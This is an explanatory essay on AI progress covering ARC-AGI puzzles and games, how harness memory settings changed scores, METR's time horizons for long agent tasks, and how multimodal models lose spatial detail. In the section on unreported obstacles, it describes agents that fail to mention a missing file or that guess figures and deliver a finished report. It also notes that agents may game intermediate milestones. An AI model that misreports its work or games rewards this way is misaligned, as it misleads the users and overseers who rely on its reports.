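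Program search needs far more computation as programs get longer. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step ones. It also can't find a rule that needs an operation nobody wrote. A better-designed search can still do reasonably well. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system that favours short programs and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2 for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

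Test-time training, the breakthrough of the 2024 contest, means briefly training a neural network on each puzzle's own examples before using it to solve that puzzle. Three examples are very little data, so teams may create more by rotating the grids or swapping the colours.

A network can solve some of these puzzles without being large or knowing anything about the world. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and revises a draft answer up to 16 times, reaches 45%. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports almost the same score for a small network trained from scratch. Leading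 language models are vastly larger, so lack of size clearly had not held them back.

Reasoning models such as o3 adapt to each puzzle without changing their parameters. They write out a possible rule, compare it with the examples and try again if it doesn't fit. The amount of reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, most of them evidently unnecessary.

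In a refinement loop, outside software runs a similar cycle, asking a model for a candidate solution, testing it on the examples, and sending back the mistakes for another attempt. A loop built by the startup Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. By late December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq was solving 75% of the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 for under $8 each.

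All of these methods use a puzzle's examples to guide or check a solution while the system is still working on it. The examples and a perfect verifier for the final answer had been available since 2019, but a language model that answered immediately could not test its guess against the examples. This qualifies Wei's argument that easily verified tasks are easy to train on, because verification was of little use until models could act on it.

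### ARC-AGI-2 and the first Grand Prize

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It used the same coloured grids but rules with more steps, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate it, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The paper introducing the benchmark, published that May, reported a score of 3% for o3.

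The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won by training a fairly small model on artificial puzzles and then adapting it to each test puzzle. The team scored 24%, far below the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. In January 2026, however, Chollet and colleagues judged that the remaining gap in accuracy was mostly an engineering problem.

They were right. On ARC Prize's list, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. Contest entrants, who must release their code and run it offline, weren't far behind. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

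### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64 by 64 grid. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. A player who presses a key and sees a block turn has to work out what the block is for, what counts as winning, and how to win. Each level builds on the earlier ones.

The scoring depends on how many actions the player takes as well as how many levels it finishes. For each level, the score is:

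S = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI used and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level the first time they played the game. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it would get 1%, though in practice the foundation stops a model that exceeds five times the baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. An AI that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus, capped at 15% according to the paper's text but 32% according to its formula.

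Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on levels 1, 2 and 4, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and never finishes level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4)/15, or about 52%. No bonus can raise a game's score above the weighted share of levels finished, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average across all games.

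At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. With five levels in each game, a model could score 0.50% by matching the baseline on the first level of about four of the 55 test games and completing no other levels.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten people finished each one. But OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is far above ordinary human performance.

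### What the models were allowed to remember

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded runs from spring 2026, when both models still scored below 1%. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for, or mistook a new game for Tetris or Breakout. They could also beat a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, then kept that idea in the second level and got stuck.

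The foundation blamed these failures on the models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) put much of the blame on the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move, and eventually lost the record of its early experiments.

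OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the test was closer to what its customers get.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted the change in principle. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark, but not to general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. OpenAI's claim to have beaten Claude Opus 5 was less well supported, because it compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on private ones.

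When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways on the semi-private games, which it shows to models but doesn't publish. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves its private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
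|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra needed little extra reasoning when its memory was preserved. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

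Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard column with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to write out its reasoning steps in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

Preserving memory seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their plans after every move. The foundation still believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to win with only its own notes. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The foundation now publishes both scores. One compares models under identical conditions, and the other measures what each model can do with its maker's tools.

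### How much the setup explains

With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about a third of what it could have on the public games. But models also became much better under the original restrictions. The best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September. By December, Faisal reported Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead at 81.2%. Constantin notes that the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. On the standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

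It is harder to say how the March models would have done with their memory intact. Part of the foundation's diagnosis probably still holds, because Opus 4.7's trouble in the game above came from a wrong theory that it remembered, and better memory would not have corrected that theory.

Models had already done much better with custom harnesses than their official scores suggested they could. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one public game when software from Duke University let it search its past moves using code, but it stayed at 0% on another. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described a harness that had a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against past moves, and use the program to plan its next moves. With this harness, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public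 games, with no change to either model's parameters.

The 99% figure is generous. Zeng and colleagues used a harness made for this kind of game, and when Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, they reran it with Fable 5 and kept the better result. Even so, the models of mid-2026 could evidently carry out every step once people had supplied the procedure. GPT-6 Astra could also organise the work itself. In its notes, it tracked objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it invented for each game.

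### Did developers train for the test?

Developers could quite easily have prepared their models for the first two benchmarks. A model can invent new puzzles, attempt them, and discard the solutions that a checker rejects. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning behind the accepted solutions and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a new one will probably resemble something the model has practised on. The foundation believes that leading models got this kind of dense practice, though Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether it happened "accidentally or intentionally".

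Chollet and colleagues' best evidence is a line in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is the standard ARC colour code, yet the test had given the model only digits and mentioned neither colours nor ARC. Gemini 3 had clearly been trained on a lot of ARC material. But the public puzzles had been online since 2019, along with years of discussion, so ordinary pretraining could explain how the model learned the code. Chollet and colleagues also say they can't measure how much the exposure helped.

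Two models that scored high on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3's games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. If high scores on the puzzles came from a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules, that ability should have helped more with the games. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the games also require exploration and memory, and the harness lowered Sol's score.

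The foundation made ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, and the private games mostly use different mechanics. To test for novelty, it checked whether one program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. Companies also agree not to retain data from the semi-private tests.

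These precautions make it unlikely that a model memorised the solutions, but a developer could still make thousands of similar games and train a model on them. OpenAI's July article discusses settings rather than training data, so it doesn't show whether Sol was trained on such games.

Comparing a model's scores on public and private games might indicate whether it was already familiar with the public ones, but the foundation has given conflicting accounts of which are harder. Its April paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This gap would suggest that Sol was already familiar with the public games if they are harder, but it is unremarkable if they are easier.

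Astra's efficiency is good evidence that it wasn't winning by trial and error. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But this doesn't rule out targeted practice. An experienced gamer also needs fewer moves to understand a new game, and the foundation hadn't chosen its human testers for skill at puzzles.

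The contest shows what work openly aimed at the benchmark can achieve. Tufa Labs won a small preview of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025 with 12.58%, using a system that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. Faisal reports that the same company won the full contest in December 2026 with 72.56%. The two contests used different games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Nobody won the $700,000 that ARC Prize offers for a score of 100%, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page.

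### What Chollet and ARC Prize expected

Chollet expected that larger language models alone would not solve ARC, and by March 2026 they still had not solved the first benchmark. He was less successful at predicting what would follow. He once said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. OpenAI's models later made the breakthroughs on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, though in Chollet's defence, those models did more than scale up the old approach.

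The ARC Prize Foundation's clearest mistake was about action efficiency. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that could finish a game would probably need far more exploration than a person. It now says this is true only of brute-force methods. Leading models tend to either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do.

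After Astra's results, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The foundation did not call Astra an AGI, and it had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the advance looked genuine but that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust it was.

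In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By December, the foundation was citing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude. It treats such results as working through a problem that people have already formalised. It is designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

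That would be a departure for the series. In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. People still easily beat models on some tests of visual perception, so AGI hasn't arrived by that standard. But most people would also struggle to come up with genuinely new ideas.

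## Long tasks: how small error rates defeat autonomous agents

An agent working alone has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose it succeeds at each step with probability p, any mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to some level s:

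n = ln s/ln p

| Success per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows quickly.

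In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. If an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half, its average is still 99%, but it now completes about 53% of its 100-step tasks because most of the mistakes fall in the harder half.

Agents can also repair their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten before they do harm has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Whether agents actually recover this well matters as much as how often they make mistakes.

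### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, because real tasks aren't divided into equal steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of agents based on these times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing.

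The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The original set had 170 tasks and the 2026 version has 228. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

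S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. For long tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each.

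Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon grew at a similar rate but was much shorter. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A user who can check the work and try again might give such an agent a two-hour task, but one who needs an 80% success rate would have to keep tasks to 25 minutes.

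### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for this gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive element:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern is expected if a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed and the agent seldom recovers from a failure.

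Under the model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, agents would need about four years to reach 99% reliability on tasks they now complete half the time.

Ord first tested the theory on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. He judged the ratio of 0.25 to be within the margin of error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR put the same model's horizons at about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio falls between the two estimates, so this model's results don't settle whether the theory is right. The theory fits GPT-5 less well, predicting an 80% horizon of 44 minutes when METR estimated 25.

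People don't fit the constant-failure-rate formula well either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the formula would give them about a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at going back to fix a failed subtask, but noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

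Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after another researcher fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. It gives the chance of completing a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than Ord had thought, and worse on short ones. Ord also pointed out that the new curve puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, at one-twentieth of what METR's curve implies. Both curves fit the data about equally well, so nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with the reliability that much useful work requires.

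But the falling risk may be an illusion too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. The riskier tasks account for most of the failures, and the safer ones keep the success rate up at greater lengths. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant risk, the fitted value of k was 0.53, even lower than the estimates that had changed Ord's mind.

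Repeated runs can test whether the risk of failure per minute is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a similar two-hour task. In METR's original data, all five leading models succeeded in both shorter runs more often than this predicts, which suggests that the risk per minute rises with task length. The newer data gave the same result for nine of ten leading models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that long tasks aren't unusually hard or easy for their length.

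Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. If the risk per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks would carry 15 times the risk of the two-minute ones. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, researchers need to lengthen a task without making its steps harder.

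### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built such a task by giving models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "grape" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after those two words is 7. The model doesn't need to plan anything or know any facts.

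All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that had done just as well on the first turn, so a short test would have missed most of the difference between them.

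Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Models might lose track of information as the conversation gets longer, or their earlier mistakes might lead them to make more. To separate these two likely causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong.

When the history contains no errors, any decline must come from the length of the conversation. Smaller models did get worse by turn 100, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. The problem of losing context therefore largely disappeared with scale, at least over 100 short turns.

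The more errors Sinha and colleagues added to a model's history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. It affected even the largest models without extended reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. A plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue the pattern of a text, and a series of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer.

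Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have shifted them away from continuing the pattern and toward getting the answer right. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns helped models without extended reasoning, which suggests that not using earlier answers accounts for at least part of the improvement.

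Self-conditioning can't explain an agent's first mistake, so it does little extra harm in a task that one mistake ruins. It matters most in tasks where mistakes can be repaired, because the agent needs to do better after making one. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in three more realistic tests of agents, including online shopping and looking up information.

In another experiment, models received many words at once and had to give the total of the numbers they stood for. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, these results would imply about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini, a difference too small to show up on a benchmark of single additions.

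Real agents can write a few lines of code that would do this job perfectly. The experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task even when its planning and knowledge are sound, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary work.

Real agents also lose context simply because the software around them discards it. In OpenAI's tests on ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model's reasoning between moves nearly tripled its score. Developers had been working on this problem for some time. *OpenAI Just Laid Out Its 2026 Roadmap* (Harvey, 2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5.2-Codex for long jobs across many files, partly through compaction.

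### Recovery and delayed rewards

Sinha and colleagues tried to reduce mistakes by asking models to verify their answers, but this did not fully remove self-conditioning. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that asking a model to reconsider can lead it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

A small rate of false alarms is enough to cancel the benefit of self-checking. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and fixes 90% of its mistakes, but also "corrects" 1% of its good steps into bad ones, its error rate is 1.09% per step. It then completes 33% of 100-step tasks, slightly fewer than it would without checking.

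Checks work better when they rely on evidence from outside the model. A crash gives a coding agent good reason to revisit its code, while an agent rereading its market analysis has only its own judgement to go on. This may be one reason agents improved so much at programming. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better use of tools.

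Training agents on long tasks is also difficult because the reward comes only at the end. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so training would rarely have a success to reinforce. A single reward for all 1,000 steps also doesn't indicate which ones mattered. Developers can reward intermediate milestones instead, but somebody has to define them, and an agent may learn to reach the milestones without finishing the job.

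Developers can partly avoid the problem by training on shorter tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to longer ones. In the addition experiment, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. R1 was trained differently and also writes more before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

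Scaling up this kind of training in 2025 produced good but not spectacular results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the forecaster ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. He saw no very large jumps, despite big increases in reinforcement learning. That pattern is consistent with rewards being hard to obtain on long tasks, but many other bottlenecks would produce it too.

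### Measurements in 2026

By early 2026, agents were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's tests include few tasks that Opus 4.6 can't do. In May, when METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

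The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any particular estimate of a horizon.

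In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks with checkable results was still exponential, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement.

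One of the new tasks asked models to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Meeting the bar presumably didn't require being useful to METR's own staff.

METR has long cautioned that its original tasks are cleaner than real jobs, since they come with full instructions and seldom involve other people. The human completion times come from contractors new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows the code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

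### What companies and forecasters expected

Measured agent performance fell short of expectations in 2025. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by about August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In November, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. Agents were improving at least as fast as the historical trend, but they could not yet be trusted with a full day's work.

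Then some forecasts proved too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Soon afterwards, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. So when the investor Sonya Huang of Sequoia declared 2026 the year of agents that April, she had better evidence than someone making the same claim a year earlier.

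OpenAI went further in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra and advertised it as handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

Newsroom America reports that, in OpenAI's own data from November, the company's models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap at 80% reliability by comparing time horizons that other people had extrapolated from general benchmark scores with those the companies observed internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as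 Google's.

Those ratios call for caution, because the longer horizons are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in much more than length. Naam was also arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. But METR's warnings about messy work would lead one to expect a gap in this direction, and the companies had little reason to make their own models look bad.

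### Obstacles that agents don't report

A success rate leaves out much of what makes an agent reliable. Princeton researchers divide reliability into four parts in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). An agent should behave the same way when someone repeats a task (consistency) and cope when conditions change (robustness). It should recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability), and its failures should do little damage (safety). The researchers conclude that a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable, so testers have to measure reliability separately.

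Two agents with the same time horizon can differ greatly on the last two parts. If an agent can't find a sales file and stops to ask for it, the user loses a few minutes. If it guesses the figures and delivers a finished report, the user may not find out until someone has acted on them.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes a problem of this kind. The company reported that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

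Since instructions helped so much, the models evidently could report many of these obstacles but often didn't. The failure is therefore more like bluffing on factual questions than a slip in a long calculation. Grading that rewards work that looks complete could encourage both, though OpenAI's results don't establish the cause. Capability and candour moved in different directions between two releases a couple of months apart.

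### Bad luck or tasks beyond the agent

In METR's repeated runs, agents' results on the same task varied much less than they would if random slips caused the failures. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's constant failure rate, its chance of success would fall from about 63% on the shortest of these tasks to 40% on the longest. Six independent attempts would then all have the same result on at most 7% of tasks, compared with the roughly two-thirds METR observed.

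Zhao cites a similar result from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. With a constant failure rate, that length would be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's data it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, because an agent that can do a task once can usually do it again.

Random slips compounding over many steps explain only part of why long tasks are difficult. A longer task is also more likely to include something the agent can't do at all, such as using an unfamiliar tool or fixing a bug it doesn't understand, and retrying won't help. The agent has the same weaknesses on short tasks, but it often fails long ones because it lacks a skill, not because of a 1% error rate.

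On long tasks, models also lost context and copied their own mistakes, which a test of single steps would not show. But larger models and extended reasoning largely removed both problems in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, and better harnesses have reduced the loss of context in practice. There is little evidence here that models still have a separate difficulty with long tasks once the individual steps are reliable.

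The weakness seemed to persist partly because people kept asking for longer tasks. METR's estimates of the task length that models could handle rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in roughly a year. Those gains came on work that a program can check, where developers had both a commercial reason to improve agents and a training signal. Performance on employees' real tasks lagged far behind, as the selection explanation predicts once the training signal is taken into account. Those tasks may also be inherently harder, since they depend on context that nobody has written down.

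## Spatial reasoning: what is lost between the image and the answer

A model can get a question about a picture wrong at the first step, without the build-up of small errors that can make a long task fail. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and short videos. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right, while people got 93.1%. The same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the games arrive as grids of numbers and there is no photograph to interpret.

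### From pixels to words

A multimodal model is a language model that also accepts images. In the usual design, software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares called patches. A neural network called the image encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adjusts each vector to reflect the rest of the picture. Another layer converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question, then writes its reasoning and answer as text.

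Resizing an image can remove fine detail and information about position. If software halves a photo's width and height, a 12-pixel gap between two parked cars shrinks to 6 pixels, and a single patch of 16 by 16 pixels can contain the whole gap and a piece of each bumper. Cutting the resized picture into patches doesn't have to lose any more information, because a patch of that size holds 768 numbers (three colour values for each of 256 pixels) and many encoders represent each patch with a vector at least that long. The information the vector keeps depends on how the encoder was trained.

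Counting is error-prone because patches don't line up with objects. One mug may cover six patches, and one patch may contain parts of two mugs. If the mugs look alike, their vectors are similar too, and the model has to work out which vectors belong to the same mug. Depth is lost when the photograph is taken, so the model has to infer it from shadows, perspective and the sizes of familiar things.

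### What captions teach an encoder

A common way to train an encoder is to show it a batch of pictures and captions and reward it for matching each picture to its own caption. For picture i, training raises the value of:

P = exp(s_ii)/Σ_j exp(s_ij)

Here s_ij is a score for how well picture i matches caption j, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch.

Suppose a photo shows a dog to the left of a bicycle, with the caption "a dog beside a bicycle". The other three captions in the batch describe a cake, a bridge and a football match. If the right caption scores 5 and the others score 0, the probability P of the right caption is e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%. An encoder that discarded the difference between left and right would get the same result.

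The difference matters only when the captions depend on it. If the right caption were "a dog to the left of a bicycle" and one of the others were "a dog to the right of a bicycle", the careless encoder would score both at 5, and P would drop to about 50%. Such pairs are rare because people seldom write down what a viewer can see, including how many books are on a shelf or how far a chair is from a wall.

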